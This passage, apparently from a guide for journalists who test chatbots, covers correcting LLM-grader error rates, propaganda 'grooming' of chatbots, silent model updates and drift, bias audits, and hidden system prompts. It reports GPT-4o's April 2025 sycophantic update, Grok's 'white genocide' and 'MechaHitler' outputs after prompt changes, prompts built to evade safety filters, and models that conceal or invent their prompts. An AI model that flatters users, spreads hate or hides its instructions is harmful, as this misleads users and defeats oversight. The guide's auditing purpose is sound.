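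Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model graders:

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity marks 5% of the pharmacy chatbot's answers as unsafe. The corrected rate is $0.02/0.87$, or about 2.3%. In 1,000 answers, about 23 are unsafe, and the grader flags 21 of them along with 29 of the 977 safe answers. More than half of the 50 flagged answers are false alarms, and the reported rate is about twice the true one.

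For a grader with these error rates, the raw figure is too high when the true rate is below 23% and too low when it is above. The correction matters most for rare harms. An observed rate of 53% would only change to about 57%.

High agreement with human graders doesn't remove the problem. The grader in this example agrees with the truth on about 97% of answers and still doubles the rate. A grader that called every answer safe would agree slightly more often. Arawjo found a similar problem in comparisons between systems. Researchers often check a model's grades against a human sample, report "substantial agreement", and then run their statistics on the raw grades. In his simulations, this could produce false findings even when agreement was high. On rating scales, the risk was worst at scores of 0.80 to 0.90 on common measures of agreement, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". On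 yes-or-no grades, better agreement reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

To use the correction, the tester needs a calibration set, a sample of answers graded by both people and the model. That sample adds uncertainty. Suppose the journalist estimated specificity from 100 safe answers and sensitivity from 100 unsafe ones, and then graded 1,000 answers to different prompts. Lee and colleagues' interval for the true rate runs from 0% to 5.8%, so the failures could all be grading mistakes. With 1,000 safe answers in the calibration set, the interval narrows to 0.4% to 4.4%. When harm is rare, human graders should spend most of their time on safe answers, because small errors in the specificity estimate affect the result most.

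The correction can also give impossible results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a classifier that judged whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper were similar. The classifier's specificity was 91 out of 94, or 96.8%, so it would flag about 3.2% of pairs even if none were similar. An observed rate below that corrects to a negative number, which the researchers replaced with zero. They also resampled whole papers to calculate their intervals, because comments on the same paper are related, like repeated answers to one prompt.

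This correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on every system. Suppose two pharmacy chatbots both give unsafe advice 2.3% of the time, but the second adds long warnings that confuse the grader and lower the grader's specificity to 92%. The grader will flag about 9.9% of the second chatbot's answers. Correcting that figure with the grader's error rates on the first chatbot gives 7.9%, which makes the second chatbot look more than three times as dangerous as the first.

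Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of error in real data. He compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and biology questions with known answers. He measured grader quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula. A perfect grader scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies every other error. In the worse of the two subjects, one comparison that used the same calibration set for both models picked the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. A tester comparing chatbots should therefore have people grade a sample of answers from each one.

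Arawjo recommends a different correction, called prediction-powered inference. People grade a random sample of the answers, and the tester adjusts their result using the model's grades:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{model's rate overall} - \text{model's rate in sample})$$

The weight $\lambda$ is near 1 for a good grader and near 0 for a useless one, so a bad grader has little effect on the result. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues reply that it can be biased if the human-graded answers aren't typical of the test, whereas Rogan–Gladen still works as long as the grader's error rates stay the same.

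A tester who can have people grade a random sample from each system should use prediction-powered inference. But if 2.3% of answers are failures, a random sample of 100 would contain only about two, too few to show how many the automated grader misses. The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage for rare harms because testers can collect harmful answers separately and use them to measure the grader's sensitivity.

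Both methods treat the human grade as the truth, but human graders also disagree with each other. When OpenAI had clinicians judge answers about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted an answer as harmful if it "could result in injury or unsafe behavior", even if it came with a warning. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. Someone else might call some of the same answers harm reduction, and no formula can settle which label is right. Publishing the grading rules with a sample of answers at least lets readers judge for themselves.

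### The dispute over Russian propaganda

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots were repeating Russian propaganda from a network of websites called Pravda. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network spread between April 2022 and February 2025, according to The Decoder. The chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers.

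NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes a network that deliberately publishes for chatbots more than for human readers, so that chatbots will pick up its claims when they search for news. Others call this "LLM grooming". Asking chatbots about stories the network has spread is a sensible way to find out whether those stories can reach users at all.

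Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published a reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They objected that NewsGuard had not released its full prompts or scoring rules, had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers as failures even when they mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation.

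They ran their own test on April 22, 2025, using the web versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They wrote or adapted 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard's report, three about widely debunked claims, and five about very specific claims in Pravda stories. They put each prompt to each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21, or 5%, supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8%, and four of those used the links to support a false claim.

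All 34 answers with links came from the narrow prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's and 20 from the researchers' own. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the main cause is "data voids", subjects that reliable outlets haven't covered and where a search finds little except propaganda. By their account, ordinary users would rarely see this propaganda.

The reply also has weaknesses. It rests on 13 prompts, each asked 32 times in total. If the within-prompt correlation were 0.5, the 416 answers would give about as much information as 25 independent ones, and a Wilson interval around the 5% would run from roughly 1% to 21%. That interval is still below 33%, but it is much wider than it would be for 416 independent answers. Results also varied between chatbots. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, compared with 5% overall, and two of its answers to the same prompt differed 17% of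 the time.

Obscure prompts also can't fully explain the gap between 33% and 5%, because ten of the reply's 13 prompts were narrow too. Scoring may explain part of it. About ten of the answers that linked to Pravda presented its claims as one side of "conflicting reports". A stricter grader might count these as failures, but that would raise the 5% rate only to about 7%. The rest of the gap could come from how NewsGuard worded its prompts, the six other chatbots it tested, changes in the chatbots between the two tests, or a much broader definition of repeating a claim. Outsiders can't tell which without NewsGuard's full prompts and scoring rules.

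Later work hasn't settled the argument. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers. The writer sided with the Harvard reply but described the test as anecdotal.

The two explanations may be compatible. An article in Lawfare argues that some false answers come from propaganda that has spread across the web and others from deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study of how chatbots cite Russian state media, notes earlier findings that hostile states may be deliberately targeting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues thought deliberate targeting unlikely, because the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other outlets have covered the subject.

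NewsGuard's 33% and the reply's 5% can both be accurate, since the two teams asked different questions and scored the answers differently. Neither team took its prompts from what people ask chatbots about Russia or Ukraine, so neither figure measures how often people would see propaganda in ordinary use.

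## Dating a finding when the model may change

The journalist's finding of 12 unsafe answers in 200 applies to the pharmacy's chatbot as it was on the days of the test. If the article appears three months later, the chain can reply that the chatbot has changed, and it may be right. To check, the journalist has to repeat the test, which requires a good record of the first one.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

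Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, and the number of sensitive questions it answered directly fell from 21 to 5 out of 100. GPT-3.5 got better at identifying primes and answered more of the sensitive questions.

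Many people took the results as proof that GPT-4 was losing ability. According to the essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they were confusing capability, what a model can do, with behavior, what it does in response to a particular prompt. In the programming task, for example, the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the automatic checker rejected those answers. In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and checked the code again. The March score stayed at 52%, while the June score rose to 70%. With only 50 problems, that gap could be chance, but GPT-4 had clearly not lost the ability to program. The formatting still mattered to any business whose software ran the code directly.

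The prime-number task had a different flaw, because the first version of the paper used only prime numbers and a model that always answered "prime" would have got a perfect score. A rerun for the essay with 500 composite numbers suggested that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". Chen and colleagues then used 500 numbers of each kind, and the March version got 84% right. Both results may be correct, since the essay's composites had no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues' included easy ones such as 16,450. The June version still answered "composite" almost every time. It had stopped writing out its reasoning, and its answers averaged 4 characters, down from 638 for the March version.

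Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots, so their study showed how much two versions can differ, not that a fixed version changed. Later papers sometimes misreport this. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), for example, describes the drop from 52% to 10% as happening "without any version change".

### What can change behind a name

A provider can replace the model behind an API name without changing the name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) count ten releases in nineteen months behind DeepSeek's API name deepseek-chat.

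A provider can also keep the same model but change something around it, such as the system prompt or the hardware. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

Finally, outsiders may be unable to repeat the test once the provider retires the model. Some retired models remain available elsewhere for a while. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September.

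A tester who requests a fixed snapshot avoids aliases that are later pointed at a new model, but the way the provider serves the snapshot can still change. Anthropic's documentation promises not to update "the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that behavior shifted under one of these IDs, and concludes that a model's behavior can change even when its weights are fixed. The model began refusing two questions about veterinary matters. It had reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but did so in every run when the researchers later tried to recreate the June setup.

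### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, ChatGPT users got a new model, then a new system prompt, then the old model again, all within six days and under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

| Date | What ChatGPT users got |
|---|---|
| April 24–25 | The old or the new model, as the update spread |
| April 26–27 | The new model |
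| Late on April 27 | The new model with a changed system prompt |
| April 28–29 | The new or the old model, during a rollback of about 24 hours |
| From April 29 | The old model |

The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. If a journalist had measured sycophancy on April 26 and OpenAI had rerun the prompts on April 30, they could have got very different results without either making a mistake. Outsiders had little information at the time to explain the difference. OpenAI had expected a subtle change, so it didn't proactively announce the update, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

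OpenAI had missed the problem before launch too. Its evaluations generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company launched the model anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Repeated tests can also miss a change if none of their prompts bring it out.

### A bias that lasted and a number that didn't

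Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, studied how long the result of a bias test stays true. In the test, a language model reads a startup pitch and a founder's profile, decides whether to invest, and names an amount in euros. The founder's name, gender and university vary. Half of the profiles list Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half a less prestigious university in the same country. Each model judged all 216 profiles 25 times.

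Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using 248,400 API calls. By the second round, Google and Mistral had each retired one of the four original models, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn a third, DeepSeek-V3.1, from the service that Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same snapshot name, and OpenAI has since announced that it will shut that model down in January 2027.

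GPT-4.1 still favored founders from elite universities in 2026, giving them 12,966 euros more on average, down from 16,950 euros in 2025. Facchini also reports the gap as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the amounts vary. By that measure, the gap fell by about a fifth, from 0.47 to 0.37. A repeat of the test five weeks later gave 0.38.

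The decline itself is uncertain. It is statistically significant if every call is treated as independent, but not if all calls with the same founder name are treated as one cluster, and there were only 36 names. There is stronger evidence that the overall pattern changed. Facchini measured nine effects, including those of gender and ethnic origin, and in a joint test that allowed for the clusters, the effects taken together differed between the two years ($p = 0.005$).

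The prompts were identical in both years, so they can't explain the change. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed the delivery or replaced the model. Facchini's 2025 records don't include the model name that the API returned, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave those answers is the code that requested it.

All 16 of the study's runs on the original pitch favored founders from elite universities. In October 2026, Facchini tried six models on six pitches, and 35 of the 36 combinations did too. The size of the gap varied much more:

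| Provider | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (same snapshot) | €16,950 ($d$ = 0.47) | €12,966 ($d$ = 0.37) |
| Google (successor) | €32,141 ($d$ = 0.42) | €21,051 ($d$ = 0.41) |
| DeepSeek (successor) | €31,421 ($d$ = 0.24) | €75,055 ($d$ = 0.77) |
| Mistral (successor) | €24,084 ($d$ = 0.23) | €19,691 ($d$ = 0.51) |

Mistral's gap shrank in euros, but its $d$ more than doubled because the new model's amounts varied much less. DeepSeek's bias shifted mostly from how much founders received to whether they were funded at all. The old model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about 30,000 euros more. The new model funded them 33 points more often but gave only about 9,000 euros more. Someone who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that DeepSeek's bias had shrunk.

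Facchini attributes the models' shared preference for elite degrees to companies training them on similar data, which reflects investors' habit of rewarding those degrees. On this account, each new model picks up the same preference, but its strength depends on how that model is trained and delivered. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Facchini also chose this bias because it was large and common to all the models, so other biases may not last as well. GPT-4.1's advantage for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero, although the study used only six French names and chance could explain the drop.

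Claude Fable 5.1's gap rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the API returned the same model name. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so the rise could be a real change or ordinary variation between runs.

New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of AI hiring tools, and each result counts as evidence for up to a year. Facchini read documents from six companies, none of which promises a year's notice before retiring a model. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice, but each gave only three months' notice for its model in the study.

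### What companies disclose

Testers could date their findings more easily if companies published what they changed and when. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, and seven that host other companies' models, on protection against silent updates. These are changes in a deployed system's behavior that the provider doesn't publicly tie to a named version and date.

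| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Uses version numbers or dates in its API model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed version that developers can request | 5 of 9 |
| Lists the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot that its safety evaluation tested | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders match an API response to the evaluation of that version | 0 of 9 |
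| Names the snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers can request the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the document doesn't identify which snapshot was tested. If a tester finds a higher failure rate than OpenAI published, outsiders can't tell whether the two tests covered the same version.

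One author did all the scoring. The other checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently, so another rater might judge borderline cases differently. Anthropic, the only company that names the snapshot it tested, meets that criterion only partly, because some of its results are the highest scores from several internal versions. The paper gives the number of companies that document changes in a version's behavior as three in one place and four in another. The zeros are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. They measured only what companies disclose, so a low score isn't evidence that a company made silent updates.

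Abraham and Bucknall propose that three kinds of change should create duties for providers. A large shift in abilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation. A measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing would require a public log entry within a set time. The log would help outside testers most because it would cover changes in how the model is delivered, which testers can't identify from the model name. Abraham and Bucknall don't specify the thresholds, and they warn that providers could tune their systems to behave well on the fixed prompts while other behavior drifts.

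One hosting company, Replicate, already identifies each version by a content hash, a string computed from the files. Any change to the files produces a different string. A tester who saves the hash can request the same version later, though they still have to trust Replicate to run that version. No other company in the sample offers this.

### Control prompts

Without such records, testers have to look for changes in the answers. The simplest method is to send a fixed set of control prompts on a schedule, with the same settings each time.

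The tester first has to measure how much answers ordinarily vary by sending the whole set twice within a short period. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Chen and colleagues did something similar with opinion questions. They found that 2.8% of answers differed between two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5, and 7.0% differed between two runs of the June version. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than repetition alone would explain.

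Kaplan also wants testers who find no change to state how large a change they could have missed. Suppose the journalist finds 12 unsafe answers in 200 in March and 12 in 200 in June. If the two samples are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.7 percentage points, so the true rate could have risen or fallen by nearly that much. If the June test instead finds 6 in 200, the drop from 6% to 3% is still smaller than its margin of error of about 4 points, so it would not be enough to support an announcement by the chain that it has fixed the problem. As with GPT-5 and GPT-4o, comparing the results prompt by prompt can be more precise.

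The control prompts should include those that produced the original finding, because a change may affect only some behavior. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The models became more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but a single score across all the prompts would not have shown these changes. Control prompts should also match the form of the original test. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which the balance of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations reversed within two months, while the API name stayed the same.

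Reasoning can also hide a change. One of Kaplan's models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan recommends testing both ways, although many chat products don't let the user switch reasoning off.

### Model equality tests

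Control prompts track particular kinds of behavior. A two-sample test checks whether a model's answers have changed in any way at all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one that needs only the text of the answers. A tester can use it as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues used the openings of Wikipedia passages and asked the model to continue them.
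2. Collect about 10 answers per prompt on the first date, and save them.
3. Collect the same number on the second date, with the same settings.
4. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and count the positions where both have the same character.
5. Calculate the distance between the two samples:

$$D = \bar{s}_{\text{old,old}} + \bar{s}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar{s}_{\text{old,new}}$$

6. Shuffle the answers to each prompt between the two dates at random and recalculate $D$, many times over. The $p$-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

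Each $\bar{s}$ is an average number of matches. Suppose two old answers match in 60 places on average, two new answers also match in 60, and an old and a new answer match in only 45. Then $D = 60 + 60 - 90 = 30$. If the model hasn't changed, an old and a new answer should match in about as many places as two old or two new ones, so $D$ should be close to zero. The shuffles show how large $D$ gets by chance.

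Gao and colleagues changed open models by either compressing them to save computing power or adding a hidden watermark to their text. With 10 answers per prompt, the test typically caught 77% of these changes. It caught the mildest compression much less often. It also did worse when it compared characters instead of the model's own units of text, which many APIs don't return.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the original models themselves. Eleven services gave answers that were detectably different from the originals', and each test cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

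Outsiders have no original version of a closed model such as GPT-6 to compare with, so they can run the test only if they saved its answers from the first date.

A positive result shows that the distribution of answers has changed, but not why it changed or whether the answers got better or worse. In Gao and colleagues' data, the distance between distributions was only moderately related to differences in programming accuracy. If the test detects a change in the pharmacy chatbot, the journalist still has to rerun the medicine questions to learn whether the advice is safer.

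A negative result is weak evidence that nothing changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that for smaller models the test usually caught compression only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. It also found large distances between copies of the same model, so testers should first compare two samples from the same day. Frequent testing adds another problem, because at $p < 0.05$ a weekly test on an unchanged model would give two or three false alarms a year.

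Cheaper methods can monitor many models at once. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends a model the letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to the first piece of its answer. The study checked 189 API services every hour for more than four months. Services at one host, Fireworks, changed about 2.2 times a year on average. Hourly checks cost an estimated $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 for the equality test. However, the method needs these probabilities, and only 23% of the services on OpenRouter return them.

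The 2026 method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues doesn't need them. It searches for prompts whose answers sometimes start with one word and sometimes with another, even at the lowest randomness setting. A tiny change in the model can change how often each word appears, so the tester only has to track those frequencies. Journalists can't set the randomness in most chat products, so they will mostly have to rely on control prompts and equality tests there.

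### What to record and when to repeat

A tester should save the following on the day of the test:

- The time of every prompt, with the time zone, the access surface, the country and the type of account.
- The model name requested or shown on screen, and any model name or version code that came back with the answer.
- All the settings, including reasoning, search, memory and randomness.
- The exact prompts and the complete answers, in files that nobody edits afterwards.
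- The grading rules and, if a model did the grading, its snapshot.
- The answers to the control prompts and enough repeated answers for an equality test.
- Copies of the provider's release notes and model list.

A year after the first round of Facchini's study, OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to confirm which model had answered. But Facchini had saved the prompts and could prove that they hadn't changed.

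The journalist should rerun at least part of the test shortly before publication. Facchini recommends repeating an audit after that when something changes, such as when the provider announces a model's retirement, redirects its name or returns a new version code. A company's claim to have fixed the problem is another good reason to repeat it. But providers don't announce every change, so testers who want to keep a finding current should also run the control prompts on a schedule, perhaps monthly. If the answers shift by more than their usual variation, testers should repeat the full test.

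The article should give the date of each result: "Between March 3 and 5, the pharmacy's chatbot gave unsafe advice in 12 of 200 answers. On June 2, it did so in 11 of 200 answers to the same questions." If the chain has since replaced the chatbot, the March result still shows what customers could have been told in March. The journalist should report it in the past tense and test the new chatbot separately.

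## Finding the cause when instructions and filters are hidden

The journalist knows how often the pharmacy's chatbot gave unsafe advice and on which dates, but not why. When it tells a customer to take two more paracetamol tablets after an hour, the same sentence could have at least six origins:

| Possible cause | Who can fix it | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned in training to agree with users | The AI company | Retrain the model |
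| The system prompt demands short answers, so the warning drops out | The pharmacy chain | Rewrite the instruction |
| A routing rule sends simple-looking questions to a weaker model | Whoever runs the router | Send medical questions to the stronger model |
| The search tool found a page with the wrong dose | The page's publisher or the chain | Correct or exclude the page |
| No filter checks dosage advice | The chain or the AI company | Add a check |
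| The account is in a trial of a new version | Whoever runs the trial | End the trial |

Other businesses that rent the model may have the same fault if it comes from training, but probably don't if it comes from the chain's instructions.

A customer seeking compensation may not need to know what caused a chatbot's error. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a tribunal ruling against a company whose chatbot invented a refund policy. The tribunal found that the company "did not take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate", regardless of what had gone wrong inside the system. The paper also cites a Shanghai court that imprisoned two developers for writing system prompts to get around a companion app's ethical limits. It concludes that legal responsibility falls on whoever controls the system prompt. That goes too far, because the Shanghai case involved deliberate evasion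 and doesn't establish who is responsible for a careless instruction or a bad search result.

Testers can easily miss an undisclosed trial. If a company tries a new version on 5% of accounts, chosen at random, a tester with ten accounts has a 60% chance of having none in the trial. The tester would need 59 accounts for a 95% chance of having at least one in it.

### The missing middle

Neumann and Singh (2025), in *Caught in the Cascade*, argue that audits tend to test either the model alone or the finished application, and that few examine how the memory, system prompts, knowledge bases and filters in between work together. These layers can overrule each other. In OpenAI's "chain of command", for instance, the company's instructions outrank the developer's, which outrank the user's. The AI company, the operator and the user each control some of the layers, and usually none of the three can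 see every layer.

In one example, a user tells a mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The application's memory adds the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, which trigger guidelines for workplace counseling. A safety filter combines these signals and escalates the case as possible burnout. Testing the model would show that it recognizes distress, and testing the application would show the escalation, but neither test would show how the memory, guidelines and filter turned a passing remark into a high-priority case.

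The example is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't measure how often such chains occur. But it raises a real difficulty because harm sometimes comes from a combination of layers, so there is no single faulty layer to find. Neumann and Singh develop this point in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026).

Suppose the pharmacy's product page says "Take two tablets" in its first line and gives the four-hour gap between doses further down, and the system prompt limits answers to under 20 words. With only the page layout or only the word limit, 1% of answers are unsafe, but with both, 20% are. Removing either one lowers the rate to 1%, so whoever wrote the page and whoever wrote the prompt can each say that their part was harmless on its own.

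### The same fact in two places

Outsiders can send a chatbot any message, but they can't write its system prompt. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) put the same information about a user in either the system prompt or the user's message and compared the results. They tested six models through APIs, one larger and one smaller from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their 50 descriptions of users covered ethnicity, politics, religion, union membership, health, and sex and sexuality.

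In one condition, the system prompt named the kind of person the model was talking to. In the other, the user's message said "I am" such a person. For each of the 50 users, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a classifier scored how negative every description was. The bias for a described group $j$ is the gap between its most and least negative descriptions across users $i$:

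$$B_j = \max_i s_{i,j} - \min_i s_{i,j}$$

The researchers averaged this over all the groups and subtracted the user-message result from the system-prompt result. A positive number means the user's identity affected the descriptions more when it was in the system prompt.

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |

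Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the largest difference. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality and worker exploitation". When the user's message gave the same information, it described centrists as valuing "pragmatism over ideological purity".

The models also ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. In five of the six models, naming the user's identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the default than naming it in the message did. When the researchers only hinted at the identity through tastes and habits, the larger models' rankings moved further if the hints were in the message.

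However, the two conditions differed in more than position. The system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message did not. That instruction could explain much of the difference. The study shows that a hidden instruction to tailor answers can change them a lot, but it doesn't isolate the effect of position.

An outside tester who types "I am a socialist" into a chatbot and gets a neutral answer hasn't shown that the product treats socialists neutrally, because the operator may take the same fact from a customer's account and put it in the system prompt along with an instruction.

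### Grok in May 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X, so outsiders could see it malfunction. For a few hours on May 14, 2025, it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reported that it did so even when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics.

Outsiders could roughly diagnose the problem from the replies alone. Grok raised the topic in answer to unrelated questions, so the questions were not the cause. The behavior started and stopped within hours, which suggested a change in Grok's instructions more than something it had learned in its original training. But outsiders couldn't rule out that other software had inserted the text or that xAI had briefly deployed a different model, and they couldn't tell who had made the change.

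xAI answered some of these questions two days later. It said that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed code review, and xAI didn't say who had made it, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The company also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

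Grok had also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same modification was responsible. The company later said it was, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Outsiders had seen both kinds of answer, but their only evidence that the same modification caused both was xAI's statement.

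### Grok in July 2025

By July, outsiders could read Grok's published prompts, but the prompts may have misled them. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the instruction the same day. Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged the toxic posts.

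On July 12, xAI blamed different instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had mistakenly brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations (experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes) and identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". Lawler, in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, pointed out that these were not the lines The Verge had seen added to the prompt a day before the update.

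If xAI's account is right, anyone who relied on the published prompt was looking at the wrong lines. But outsiders can't check the account. In its statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), xAI named the three lines but didn't report how often Grok misbehaved with and without each of them, so the statement doesn't rule out that the published instruction also contributed.

Outsiders can sometimes disprove an explanation even when they can't find the right one. Musk said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist, antisemitic posts* reports that the historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified". A single thread in which Grok started the abuse unprompted would show that manipulation by users was not the only cause.

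Within days, the new Grok 4 was answering "Hitler" when asked for its surname (Willison, 2025). This time, xAI told the model not to search the web or X for information about its own identity, or trust what those sources said about it, which suggests that the answer came from search results. Grok had produced two similar outputs in about a week, with different causes and fixes.

Grok 4 also displayed summaries of its reasoning. TechCrunch and others read them and found that the model seemed to look up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. Testers should save any reasoning summaries, searches and sources that a product shows, because these may include a step that the final answer leaves out.

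### How far to trust a published or leaked prompt

The July incident shows that a published prompt can be incomplete, because other software can add text before the model receives it. Prompts that users extract from a chatbot are even less reliable, because the model may invent a plausible prompt or may have been told to keep the real one secret. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure service suggested that its customers tell the model to decline to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

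Lin and colleagues collected the prompts of 88 AI products from six online collections of leaked and published prompts. To check them, they looked for other copies of the same product's prompt and measured the overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2 \times \text{matching characters}}{\text{length of one copy} + \text{length of the other}}$$

They found another copy for 50 of the 88 prompts. The overlap was above 70% for only 22 of these, and just eight were nearly identical.

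A low similarity score between two copies doesn't prove that a prompt is fake. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6's prompt had 102,000 characters and another had 237,000, because the longer one included descriptions of the model's tools. Even if the longer copy contained all of the shorter one, the score would be only 60%. A high score doesn't prove that a prompt is real either, because one collection may have copied from another. For the 38 prompts without a second copy, Lin and colleagues relied on the collectors, who said that they extracted each prompt in several separate chats and compared the results. Comparing chats catches random inventions, but not a passage that the model always leaves out.

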